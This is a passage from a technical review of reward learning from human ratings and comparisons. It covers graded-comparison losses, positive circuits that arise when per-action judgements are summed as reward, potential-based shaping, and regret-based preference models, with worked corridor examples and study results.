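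The eight people in the paper's human study rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. They chose their own number of classes, could extend the scale if they saw something worse than their lowest grade, and could skip clips they were unsure about. They used between 4 and 12 classes, and some gave a particular rating only once. The researchers trained models on 100 ratings from each person:

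| Task | People | Final return with R4 | Final return with White and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 7 | −27.65 | −44.62 |
| Hopping | 6 | 1,410 | 724 |

Returns were only slightly lower than with simulated ratings. However, the participants had received guidance on how to order typical behaviours, such as ranking several hops above one hop and one hop above a fall, and most of them worked in computing or AI. Since both methods used the same ratings from each person, the study is good evidence that R4 handles uneven, personal scales better than the other method. It doesn't show that a person should use 12 classes instead of 4.

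*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) combines classification and numerical fitting by training one model to predict a rating both as a category and as a number. The model learns how much weight to give each prediction. Across six simulated environments, this combination did better than either objective with a fixed weight. The researchers assume that people partly sort behaviour into types and partly place it on a continuous scale, which may explain the result.

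### Grades in a comparison

People can also grade a comparison, for example by saying that one answer from a language model is "slightly better" than another. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that the developers of Llama 3 collected four levels of preference, then treated the two strongest as the same and discarded the rest.

Liu and colleagues turn each grade into a number Z between 0 and 1. "Better" is 1, "the same" is 0.5 and "worse" is 0, with further grades in between. If the model gives the two answers rewards r₁ and r₂, the loss is

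−Z log σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − Z) log σ(r₂ − r₁)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts the difference in reward between two answers into a probability that the first is better. When the only scores allowed are 0 and 1, the loss based on this probability is the standard loss for comparisons.

The central assumption is that Z is right on average. If 70% of the population prefers the first answer, the average Z that annotators give must be 0.7, whatever grades they can choose from. The loss is linear in Z, so its expected value depends only on that average. With unlimited data, binary and graded comparisons would therefore lead to the same model.

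Finer grades help when data are limited, because they vary less around the average than binary labels do. To match a true value of 0.7 on average, an annotator with two options must choose 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. An annotator who can also choose 0.5 can reach the same average by giving 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, which lowers the variance to 0.06. With five options of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, choosing only between 0.5 and 0.8 lowers it to 0.02. Matching the precision of one such five-level label would take about ten binary labels.

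Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, graded comparisons never have a higher Rademacher complexity than binary ones, and exact probabilities have the lowest. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models can fit random noise. A lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data, though it doesn't guarantee that any particular model will be more accurate.

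They tested this by training two small language models as reward models. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench, a set of comparisons that differed from the training data.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a third option. On data like the training set, accuracy stayed between 93% and 94% in every case. Another experiment kept the number of examples fixed and varied the share of ties. Making a quarter of the examples ties raised Gemma's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 84.9% but left Llama's almost unchanged. Training only on ties failed completely.

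A program generated these grades from a larger reward model's probabilities, drawing them so that they were right on average. The experiment therefore tests what happens when the assumption holds, not whether people's grades satisfy it. "Slightly better" usually describes how strong one person's preference is, whereas Z should reflect how many people share it. If everyone slightly prefers the same answer, the right value is 1 and a grade of 0.75 is biased. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer, but annotators would then have to guess other people's opinions instead of reporting their own.

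### Random errors and personal habits

More data can reduce random errors in graded scores. If someone who means 7 gives a 6 as often as an 8, the average will still be close to 7. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) found no general advantage for comparisons, which previous work often presumes are safer because people find them easier. In each of ten environments, they trained a reward model on each of six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that assign a value to a group of similar states and actions, and comparisons between such groups.

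Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments, and the two kinds based on descriptions generally did best. When Metz and colleagues added errors, ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than descriptions did. The errors were random and independent, so the simulation did not include a rater who is always harsh or whose standards drift.

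They also found that a reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well a system trained on it performed. Some systems did well even when the correlation was weak, and others did badly when it was strong. So although binary labels and graded scores had similar correlations in the button-pressing study, they might not train equally good policies.

Collecting more scores from the same people does not average out their scoring habits. Suppose Ana usually gives 3 and gives a 5 to a correct action, while Ben usually gives 8 and gives a 6 to a mistake. A model trained on the pooled raw scores learns that the mistake is better. Binary labels would avoid this if Ana labelled the correct action "good" and Ben labelled the mistake "bad", because each would have applied their own standard before answering. With a finer scale, the algorithm has to adjust for those standards.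 If the data record who gave each score, it can subtract each person's average and get +2 for the correct action and −2 for the mistake. This works only if the two people saw behaviour of similar quality. Otherwise, Ben's higher average might be a fair judgement of a better robot.

A similar correction can reduce the effect of drift within one session. If a person's standard rises slowly, two scores given a few seconds apart reflect nearly the same standard, so an algorithm can treat the behaviour with the higher score as preferred and ignore small differences that may be errors. This method discards the size of the difference, and the algorithm learns less about how behaviour early in the session compares with behaviour near the end.

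Habits can even be useful to an algorithm that learns them. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, each answered from −5 to 5. They compared two methods of using the answers of up to 20 people to predict how the other 19 had answered. One method averaged the answers and pulled the result towards the overall pattern in the data. The other was a neural network that received each person's answers separately, so it could learn how that person's scores related to everyone else's.

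With answers reduced to two options, the network needed about 17 people to match the average of 18 people. With five points on the scale it needed 44% fewer people than averaging, and with 11 points 54% fewer. The network needs fewer people because averaging discards information. To estimate the share of people who would answer −2 or lower, averaging only counts how many of the sampled answers are −2 or lower. It ignores whether an answer above that line is −1 or 5, and whether it came from someone who is usually negative. If a habitually harsh person gives a −1, others probably feel more positive, and the network can use this.

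The grades therefore contained information about other people's opinions, but an algorithm needed data on the individual raters to extract much of it. Two features of the study probably bias this result in opposite directions. Kagrecha and colleagues derived the two-point and five-point answers from the 11-point ones, so people never used the coarser scales. The same 39 people also answered every question, which is rare when a project hires many annotators for a few tasks each. With only a few scores from each person, an algorithm cannot distinguish a harsh rater from one who happened to see bad behaviour, and the extra grades may then reflect the rater's habits more than the behaviour.

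## What goes wrong when judgements of actions are added up as reward?

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms add up the numbers they receive. If those numbers are judgements of single actions, a system can learn the wrong behaviour even from a trainer who never makes a mistake.

Suppose a trainer in the two-state corridor labels every step forward 1 and every step back 0, and the algorithm treats these labels as rewards with γ = 0.9. Walking from s1 to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and then the episode ends and the labels stop. But the system could also step forward from s1, step back from s2, and repeat this forever. Half of its steps would earn nothing, but the other half would keep earning:

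1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

A system that maximises the total therefore paces between the two states and never reaches the goal. Whether this happens depends on how the designer turns judgements into numbers:

| Coding | Forward | Back | Total for finishing | Total for pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 5.26 |
| Labels of +1 and −1 | 1 | −1 | 1.9 | 0.53 |
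| Raw scores | 8 | 3 | 15.2 | 56.3 |
| Raw scores minus 5 | 3 | −2 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Raw scores minus 8 | 0 | −5 | 0 | −23.7 |

The first two rows encode the same labels and the last three encode the same scores, so the trainer's opinion doesn't explain the differences. A learner that maximises only the next score, as TAMER does, goes forward in every row once it has learned both scores, because *forward* always has the higher score.

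Adding a constant c to every score adds more to the total for a long path than for a short one. The two-step route to the goal gains c + 0.9c = 1.9c, while a path that never ends gains c / (1 − 0.9) = 10c. The system is therefore rewarded for staying in the corridor when scores are high and for leaving when they are low. With scores of 8 and 3, finishing is better only if the designer subtracts more than about 5.08 from every score, so subtracting 5, the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 10, is not quite enough.

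Subtracting too much causes the opposite problem. Suppose the designer subtracts 12 from each score, so that *forward* counts as −4, and the system is three steps from the goal in a longer corridor. Walking there earns a total of −4 − 3.6 − 3.24 = −10.84. If a pit beside the system also ends the episode, and the trainer gives jumping into it a 3, jumping earns −9, so a system that maximises its total reward will jump.

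The discount factor also affects whether finishing is worth more than pacing. With labels of 1 and 0, finishing from s2 is worth 1, while stepping back and then pacing is worth γ / (1 − γ²). That is 0.94 for γ = 0.6 and 1.37 for γ = 0.7, and it exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.62.

### Positive circuits in real training

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, called this the positive circuits problem. A positive circuit is a loop of behaviour whose scores add up to more than zero. They expected such loops to be common because people praise more than they punish. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER on Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 had given more praise than punishment in total. With γ = 0.99, a loop that averages 0.5 per step has a discounted return of about 50, which may be higher than that of any route to the goal.

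Knox and Stone first tested this with the reward models that 19 people had produced while training TAMER on Mountain Car. A version of Sarsa used each model's predictions as its reward and trained for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors. With γ = 1, all 19 cars got the worst possible result, failing to reach the top within the 400 steps allowed. With γ = 0.99, 18 failed in the same way. Yet all 19 cars collected more predicted human reward per episode with γ = 1 than with γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the cars trained with γ = 1, and each was going round a loop.

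However, the 19 people had trained a learner that considered only the next score, and they might have given different scores to one that looked further ahead. In a second experiment, people therefore trained the learner whose discount factor was being tested. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2015) gives the fullest account, including the 2012 data and further studies.

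People recruited on Mechanical Turk used two keys, worth +1 and −1, to teach a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 moves. The learning algorithm, VI-TAMER, predicts the trainer's scores as TAMER does but uses the predictions as rewards. It updated the value of every cell about 40 times per move, so its behaviour was close to optimal for the scores it received. If the robot failed, it was therefore more likely because of the goal of maximising total scores than because of slow learning.

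Knox and Stone analysed 42 trainers, 7 to 10 for each of five discount factors. Training stopped after the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. The robots did worse as γ rose. Robots with γ = 0 reached the water all five times significantly more often than robots with γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), but not significantly more often than those with γ = 0.7. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained a positive circuit. Half of the people who had punished more than they praised had still created one.

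At each discount factor γ, the robots that never found the water were the ones whose trainers' ratio of praise to punishment exceeded a certain level, and that level fell as γ rose. We would normally expect failing robots to receive less praise than successful ones, so this pattern is good evidence that praise caused the failures.

Some trainers seem to have adapted to the algorithm. With γ at 0.99 or 1, most trainers gave more punishment than praise. One person training a robot with γ = 0.9 reported that the robot responded little to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. The scores people give therefore depend partly on how the algorithm uses them, and a trainer who has to punish constantly to get results is not just reporting how good each action is.

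Earlier systems had mostly avoided the problem by using low discount factors. Knox and Stone list values from 0.7 to 0.9, compared with 0.9 or more for programmed rewards. The only higher value, 0.99, came from a system that acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead still shrank to 0.13 of its size. With γ = 0.75, an endless loop is worth only four times its average score per step, and a fairly large reward at the goal can match that.

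### Sending the learner back to the start

Another remedy, besides lowering γ, is to return the corridor system to s1 when it reaches the goal instead of ending the episode. A system that always went forward would then keep collecting scores too. With raw scores of 8 and 3, going forward forever is worth 8 / (1 − 0.9) = 80, and pacing is still worth 56.3. Subtracting 5 from every score changes these values to 30 and 6.3, and subtracting 8 changes them to 0 and −23.7. The gap stays at 23.7 because every policy now takes the same number of steps, so subtracting a constant lowers all their values equally.

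Knox and Stone tried this in the maze with 107 trainers. The robot went straight from the water to the starting cell, and the algorithm treated the task as one unbroken run. Success was then generally high for every discount factor below 1 and no longer depended on which one was used. The highest share of complete successes came with γ = 0.99. The two maze studies recruited people at different times, which could affect the comparison between them. A later experiment randomly assigned people to the continuing version or the version with episodes. It used γ = 0.99 and added a pit closer to the start than the water. Robots in the continuing version were far more likely to reach the water ten times than robots in the version with episodes (p < 0.0001, with 15 and 16 trainers).

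The pit was there to stop trainers from succeeding by punishing every move. That can work in a maze whose only exit is the goal, because the robot will hurry to leave. With a pit nearby, the quickest way to end the punishment is to fall in. Knox and Stone therefore reject making all scores negative, which would require a designer to know in advance that every ending is a good one.

**Adding up scores can also teach a system more than its trainer showed it.** Knox and Stone blocked the best route for robots that had reached the water five times in the continuing maze. Nine of the 19 robots trained with γ = 0.99 still found another way to the water, compared with one of 14 with γ = 0.9, one of 12 with γ = 1, and none with values below 0.9. In another test, the robots started from ten cells off the best route, and 18 of the 19 trained with γ = 0.99 reached the water from all ten cells. These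 robots may have explored more of the maze during training, which could explain part of their success. But a robot that only maximises the next score cannot work out a detour through cells where nobody has scored it.

These benefits depended on updating the value of every cell, which is impossible in most realistic tasks. Another version of the algorithm, like many standard methods, mostly updated cells near the robot's current position. In the continuing maze, its median robot first reached the water after 250 moves, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone suspect that generous scoring was again the cause. All values started at zero, so places where the robot had received praise looked better than places it had never visited. The zero point therefore still affected where the robot explored, even though it no longer affected the best possible policy.

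In the maze with a pit and separate episodes, this weaker algorithm was significantly more successful than VI-TAMER at reaching the water ten times (p = 0.04), probably because its planning was too limited to find some of the positive circuits. **When the total of the scores is the wrong thing to maximise, a better optimiser can produce worse behaviour.** Knox and Stone recommend maximising only the next score in current applications, and leave far-sighted learning in continuing tasks to further research.

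### Which scores can an algorithm safely add up?

Although labels of 1 and 0 fail in the corridor, some other judgements of single actions survive addition. The exact advantage is one of them, provided that the trainer always measures it against the same policy. If V is that policy's state value and s′ is the next state, the advantage is:

A(s,a) = expected value of [R + γV(s′)] − V(s)

Suppose the system visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. In the discounted sum of its advantages, the first step contributes +γV(s₁) and the second contributes −γV(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens at every later step. If the path ends at a goal, where V is zero, only the first value is left. On a path that never ends, the leftover term shrinks to zero because of the discounting. On average, then:

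total of advantages = total of rewards − V(s₀)

V(s₀) depends only on where the system starts. Subtracting it lowers the total of every policy by the same amount, so all policies keep their order and the gaps between them. The corridor confirms this. The table shows what finishing and pacing are worth if the algorithm adds up exact scores of each kind:

| What the trainer's scores measure | Total for finishing | Total for pacing |
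|---|---|---|
| One-step reward R | 9 | 0 |
| Optimal advantage A* | 0 | −9 |
| Advantage over the random policy | 2.53 | −6.47 |
| Optimal action value Q* | 18 | 85.7 |
| Policy label of 1 or 0 | 1.9 | 5.26 |

In the first three rows, finishing beats pacing by exactly 9. Scoring actions by Q* fails badly, because adding up the scores counts later consequences more than once. So a trainer who foresees consequences perfectly can harm this kind of learner more than one who sees only the immediate payoff.

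The difference between an advantage and a reward is an example of potential-based shaping. Shaping means giving a learner extra rewards to speed it up. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For an exact advantage, the potential is V. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known faults in learners trained with shaping rewards to extra rewards that were not based on a potential. They also proved that potential-based rewards preserve the optimal policy for any choice of potential. Without more knowledge of the task, any other added reward may change the optimal policy.

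A constant bonus is potential-based in a task that never ends but not in a task with an ending, which explains the effect of sending the robot back to the start. In a task that never ends, giving every state the potential −c / (1 − γ) adds exactly c to the reward at each step. In a task with an ending, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines the potential of the final state as zero, so no choice of potential gives the last step the same bonus as the others.

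### A test for any set of scores

Labels of +1 and −1 are not a potential-based version of the corridor's reward, yet they led to the right policy. Skalse and colleagues account for such cases by describing *all* the changes to a reward function that keep the optimal policies of a given task. Their condition involves a value Ψ(s) for each state. New rewards R₂ keep the same optimal policies if one can choose these values so that, for every state and action,

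expected value of [R₂ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that were optimal under the old rewards and for no others. Ψ is then the optimal state value under the new rewards, and the condition says that the old best actions, and only those, achieve it.

We can use this to check a coding that scores *forward* as 1. Ψ is zero at the goal, so equality at the last step requires Ψ(s2) = 1, and equality at the step before requires Ψ(s1) = 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The total for going back from s2 must then be less than 1. If going back is labelled 0, the total is 0 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, so the coding fails. If it is labelled −1, the total is 0.71 from s2 and also from s1, where it must be less than 1.9, so the coding passes. More generally, a trainer who gives every step forward the same positive score must punish a step back by more than 0.71 times that amount.

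This test requires knowing where each action leads, and a coding that passes in one task may fail in another. Potential-based shaping is safer because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever states the actions lead to and wherever the system starts. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this 1999 result.

Skalse and colleagues also define S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action but keeps the action's average reward the same. It never affects which policy is optimal. If a throw succeeds half the time, a trainer can score it 5 every time, or 10 after a success and 0 after a failure, and an algorithm with enough data would learn the same policy either way. An advantage therefore needs to match the shaped reward only on average. A trainer who scores after seeing the result adds noise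 but no lasting error, as long as the scores average to the right value.

### Advantages that change during training

The guarantee for advantages requires a fixed potential, but in the experiments on changing standards, people's scores shifted with the learner's behaviour. Bahrpeyma points out that the classical theorem covers fixed potentials, whereas in practice both the learner and the feedback change during training.

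In the corridor, an algorithm that stores exact advantages and adds them up as reward can favour pacing over finishing. Suppose the system always steps back at first, and the trainer scores both actions in s2. Their advantages over this policy are +10 for *forward* and 0 for *back*. The system learns to go forward from s2, and the trainer then scores the actions in s1, whose advantages are +9 for *forward* and 0 for *back*. Each score was exact when the trainer gave it, but when the algorithm adds up the stored scores, finishing is worth 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 and pacing is worth 9 / 0.19 ≈ 47.4.

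New scores would correct the mistake. Once the system is pacing, stepping forward from s1 has an advantage of 0, because the system always undoes the step. If this 0 replaces the old +9, finishing is worth 9 and pacing is worth 0. So the outcome depends on how quickly the algorithm replaces old scores. An algorithm that learns an advantage function once from comparisons and then keeps it fixed doesn't have this problem, though it may have others.

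### Three algorithms, three kinds of feedback

Since nobody knows in advance which quantity a trainer will report, an algorithm that worked with several would be useful. Shah and colleagues looked for one by analysing how COACH and their variant, E-COACH, behave when the feedback exactly equals the one-step reward, the policy label (1 or 0) or the advantage over the current policy.

E-COACH uses COACH's eligibility trace without letting older actions fade, and shrinks the update at step t by γᵗ:

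e ← e + ∇log π(a|s)

θ ← θ + α γᵗ f e

Collecting the terms for a single action shows that E-COACH multiplies that action's ∇log π by γᵗ times the discounted sum of its own score and all later scores. E-COACH therefore adds up scores, unlike a COACH learner whose trace fades immediately.

When the scores are one-step rewards, that sum estimates Q, as the policy gradient requires. When they are exact advantages, the later scores cancel out on average, as they do in COACH's trace. Shah and colleagues conclude that E-COACH converges in both cases. However, it is only guaranteed to converge to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some nearby policy is better, so it may stop short of the best policy.

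To argue for policy labels, they first prove that if every policy that is optimal for the labels is also optimal for the real task, then a policy close to an optimal one for the labels also earns close to the best return in the real task. They then prove that policy labels meet this condition. A system that always does what the trainer wants earns a label of 1 at every step, for a total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, and each wrong action removes one of these terms, so no other behaviour can earn as much.

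**That proof assumes that the labels never stop.** With γ = 0.9, a label of 1 at every future step adds up to 10. In the corridor, the policy the trainer wants collects only two labels before the episode ends, for a total of 1.9, while pacing totals 5.26. So the optimal policy for the labels is not optimal for the task, and the first theorem no longer applies. If E-COACH starts by choosing at random, finishing from s2 is worth 1 in labels and stepping back about 1.88, so even its first updates favour stepping back on average.

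The theorem would hold if the system kept receiving a label of 1 after reaching the goal, but a person who sees the robot arrive has no reason to keep pressing "correct". It would also hold if the system returned to s1 and the trainer kept labelling, or, in the corridor, if the labels were +1 and −1. Shah and colleagues use the same argument to show that Q-learning finds the trainer's policy from labels, so their proof has the same gap.

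They also compared E-COACH, Q-learning and TAMER in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Each algorithm trained for 150 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and the results are averages over ten runs.

| Feedback | E-COACH | Q-learning | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step reward | Did well | Did well | Failed |
| Policy label | Did well | Did well | Did well |
| Advantage | Did well | Did well | Had difficulty |

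TAMER's failure with one-step rewards is consistent with the corridor example, where both actions in s1 earn 0. Its difficulty with advantages is harder to explain. The action with the highest advantage is always the best one under the current policy, so TAMER should work if it can track the changing scores. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that MacGlashan and colleagues found that TAMER did well with advantage feedback.

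The good results with policy labels seem to conflict with the corridor example. The paper's description of the experiment omits the discount factor and what happened to the labels at the goal, either of which could explain the difference. So the experiment can't show that adding up labels is safe in a task that ends.

Q-learning worked with advantages, but there is no proof that it should. The algorithm is designed for a fixed reward, whereas here the scores and the policy change in response to each other. Shah and colleagues conjecture that gradually lowering the learning rate could make both settle. Q-learning may have worked because the system revisits every cell in a small grid, so new scores soon replace outdated ones.

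Shah and colleagues criticise how the original COACH handles discounting. In their five-state example, going right gives a reward of 10 at once, while going left gives 4 and then 10. With a discount factor of γ, going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH has no γ in its update, and they argue that with one-step rewards it behaves as if γ were 1 and goes left whatever the actual value of γ.

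This is accurate if COACH's trace never fades. Otherwise, a score given k steps after an action counts towards that action with weight λᵏ, so λ partly acts as a discount factor. With λ = 0.5, COACH would value going left at 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so it would go right. Shah and colleagues recognise that λ discounts later scores, but point out that, unlike γᵗ, it doesn't reduce the weight of updates late in an episode.

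λ therefore also determines how far COACH adds up a trainer's judgements. If a designer clears the trace at the end of each episode and codes labels as 1 and 0, pacing in the corridor earns more than finishing when λ exceeds about 0.62. The TurtleBot ordinarily used a λ of 0.95, but its trainer gave labels of +1 and −1, so finishing would still earn more.

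## Do comparisons of behaviour measure return or regret?

Someone who compares two clips of behaviour gives neither of them a score, so an algorithm has to infer scores from the choices. The usual method starts with an untrained reward model. It adds up the rewards that the model predicts for each clip, which gives the clip's partial return, and turns the difference into a probability with the logistic function σ, as in the loss for graded comparisons:

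P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(partial return of clip 1 − partial return of clip 2)

Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible. If the model gives two clips the same total reward, the probability that a person prefers either one is 50%, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training raises the preferred clip's total by 1, the probability of that choice rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest total predicted reward.

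This method assumes that people consider only the reward collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also care about where a clip starts and ends. They imagine a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall that stops just before the crash. In another clip, a car that was about to crash escapes with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the car has lost nothing yet, but most people would probably prefer the second clip.

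### The regret model

Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the clip with less regret, to which each action adds the gap between the best value available in its state and the value of the action itself:

regret(clip) = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)] = −Σ A*(s,a)

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

A clip of optimal actions has no regret, and every mistake adds some. If each action always leads to the same next state, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel. Without discounting, this leaves:

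regret(clip) = V*(first state) − [partial return + V*(last state)]

Regret therefore includes the partial return, but it is also lower when a clip ends in a good state, and it adjusts for how good the starting state was. The car heading for the wall has high regret because its last state is much worse than its first.

In the two-state corridor, the models make quite different predictions about clips of a single step:

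| Choice | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| *Forward* from s1 over *back* from s1 | 50% | 71% |
| *Forward* from s1 over *back* from s2 | 50% | 87% |
| *Forward* from s2 over *back* from s2 | over 99.9% | 87% |
| *Forward* from s2 over *forward* from s1 | over 99.9% | 50% |

Both actions in s1 collect a reward of 0, so the partial return model predicts that people will choose between them at random. Their regrets are 0 and 0.9, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the action with lower regret 71% of the time, since σ(0.9) is 0.71. The last row is less favourable to the regret model, which predicts that people will be indifferent between a clip that reaches the goal and one that only gets closer to it, because both show the best action available.

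The percentages depend on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward in the corridor would raise the 71% to 86%, though the 50% entries would stay the same. A fair test of the two models therefore requires fitting a scale for each.

The two models make the same predictions if each action always has the same result, both clips start in the same state, and both run to the end of the task. The first states then have the same value and the last states have a value of zero, so only the partial returns differ. Going *forward, forward* from s1 earns a return of 9, and *back, forward, forward* earns 8.1. The regrets are 0 and 0.9, so both models predict that 71% of choices will favour the direct route. Comparisons of complete runs like these therefore cannot show which model describes people better. If the clips start in the same state but don't both run to the end, the first state's value still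 cancels, as the algebra in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows, and the models differ only because the regret model counts the value of the last state.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested the models with Mechanical Turk workers. The task was to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and either ended the task. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick. A coin earned $1 and a roadblock cost $1. The participants learned these dollar amounts and practised driving the van, so the researchers knew which reward they were supposed to have in mind.

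Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers deliberately included many pairs for which the two models favour different clips. They excluded 58 of the 143 participants for doing poorly on a test of the rules and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 comparisons.

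One analysis grouped pairs of clips by their difference in partial return. Within these groups, people still tended to choose the clip in which the van's position improved more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. This is good evidence that partial return doesn't fully explain people's choices, whether or not regret is the right replacement.

The researchers also measured how well each model predicted comparisons that they had held back when fitting its scale:

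| Model | Average loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Regret's three terms with free weights | 0.548 | 58% |

The last column is e^−loss, the probability a model would have to give every answer to get the same average loss. Regret did better than partial return, but neither model predicted individual choices well, partly because no model can get a loss below 0.693 on answers of "same".

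The model with free weights gives separate weights to the value of the first state, the partial return and the value of the last state. The partial return model corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and the regret model to −1, 1 and 1. The best fit was −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People therefore weighted the value of the last state almost as much as the regret model does, but the value of the first state only about half as much. In the corridor, halving the weight of the first state would give *forward* from s2 a score of −5 + 10 = 5 and *forward* from s1 a score of −4.5 + 9 = 4.5. People would then prefer the clip that reaches the goal in 62% of comparisons, instead of the 50% that the regret model predicts.

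### Policies from the two learned rewards

A model that predicts choices slightly better may not produce a better policy, so Knox and colleagues learned a reward function under each model and calculated the optimal policy for each reward function. They scored the policies so that random driving got 0 and the best possible driving got 1, and called any score above 0.9 near-optimal.

With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, although the regret model's average score was nearly always higher. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model did so more often. The difference in scores was statistically significant except in the smallest samples.

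The gap was far larger when the researchers used only the first 1,437 comparisons they collected. The policy from the regret model scored 0.999, while the policy from the partial return model scored −12.7, much worse than random driving. They had collected the remaining comparisons specifically to help the partial return model.

The failure occurred because comparisons of three-move clips cannot reveal a constant added to every reward. The constant raises the total of every such clip equally, so it cancels when people compare two of them. But it can determine whether the van should finish its delivery or drive around forever, as it did when an algorithm added up scores in the corridor. Some of the later comparisons included clips in which the van finished early. The algorithm counted the missing moves as 0, which fixed the constant's value. When the researchers removed only these comparisons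 from the full data, the score fell to −12.7 again. Most of this gap therefore comes from missing information about endings, which a modest change to the data can supply, and is weak evidence about how people choose.

### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues also ask what an algorithm could learn from unlimited comparisons if people followed one of the models exactly. They prove that regret-based comparisons of every possible pair of clips determine the optimal policies. Only clips of optimal actions have zero regret, so these clips rank highest, and the algorithm can identify the best actions from them.

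Partial return does not always provide this information. Besides the undetermined constant, comparisons of one-step clips cannot reveal the discount factor, because a single reward involves no discounting. A third problem arises when people choose without errors and actions have uncertain results.

Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The gamble earns 0.5 on average if the win is worth 11 and loses 0.5 on average if the win is worth 9, so it is the better choice only in the first case. A person who always prefers the higher partial return will rank winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing in both cases, so their choices don't show whether the system should gamble. A person who judges by regret will prefer both outcomes of the gamble to the safe action in the first case, and the safe action to both outcomes in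 the second.

An algorithm can infer the missing information from occasional errors, because people who follow the partial return formula make fewer errors when the difference in partial return is larger. But they would choose the safe result over the win only about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. The algorithm would need a very large number of comparisons to tell these rates apart.

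The theorem about regret guarantees the right policy for the task that people saw, but not the right reward function. If A* were used as the reward, every action would have the same advantage as before, so people who judge by regret would make the same choices. The difference matters if the environment changes. A learned reward function that penalizes brick roads is still useful on a new map, whereas an advantage depends on where the roads lead. Knox and colleagues tested their learned rewards on 100 other maps, and the regret model did at least as well as the partial return model at every sample size. However, their reward functions could only assign fixed values to things like coins and sheep, which makes it easier to separate the reward from the advantage.

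### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most systems that learn from comparisons assume that people judge behaviour by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what these systems learn if people judge by regret instead.

Both models sum a function g over each clip and apply σ to the difference between the two sums. The algorithm fits g to people's choices. If people judge by partial return, g approximates the one-step reward. If they judge by regret, the same fit makes g approximate A*. The designer still calls g a reward and gives it to a reinforcement learning algorithm, which adds it up over time.

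If g equals A* exactly, this mistake does not change the optimal policy, for the reason given earlier about potential-based shaping. The discount factor makes no difference either, because the best action in each state earns 0 and every other action earns less.

However, an algorithm that learns from clips of equal length may learn A* plus some constant c. In the corridor, with γ = 0.9, finishing from s1 would be worth 1.9c, while bumping into the end wall forever would be worth 10c − 9. If c exceeds about 1.11, the system never finishes. If c is negative, the system may prefer a quick but bad ending, as in the earlier example of the pit.

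Knox and colleagues tested how much this matters with simulated people who judged by regret. They did 1,080 runs, using 90 very small grids, datasets of 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, clips of one or two steps, and choices with and without errors. In each run they used the learned function in two ways. One system treated it as a reward and maximised the total, and the other treated it as an advantage and picked the action with the highest value in each state.

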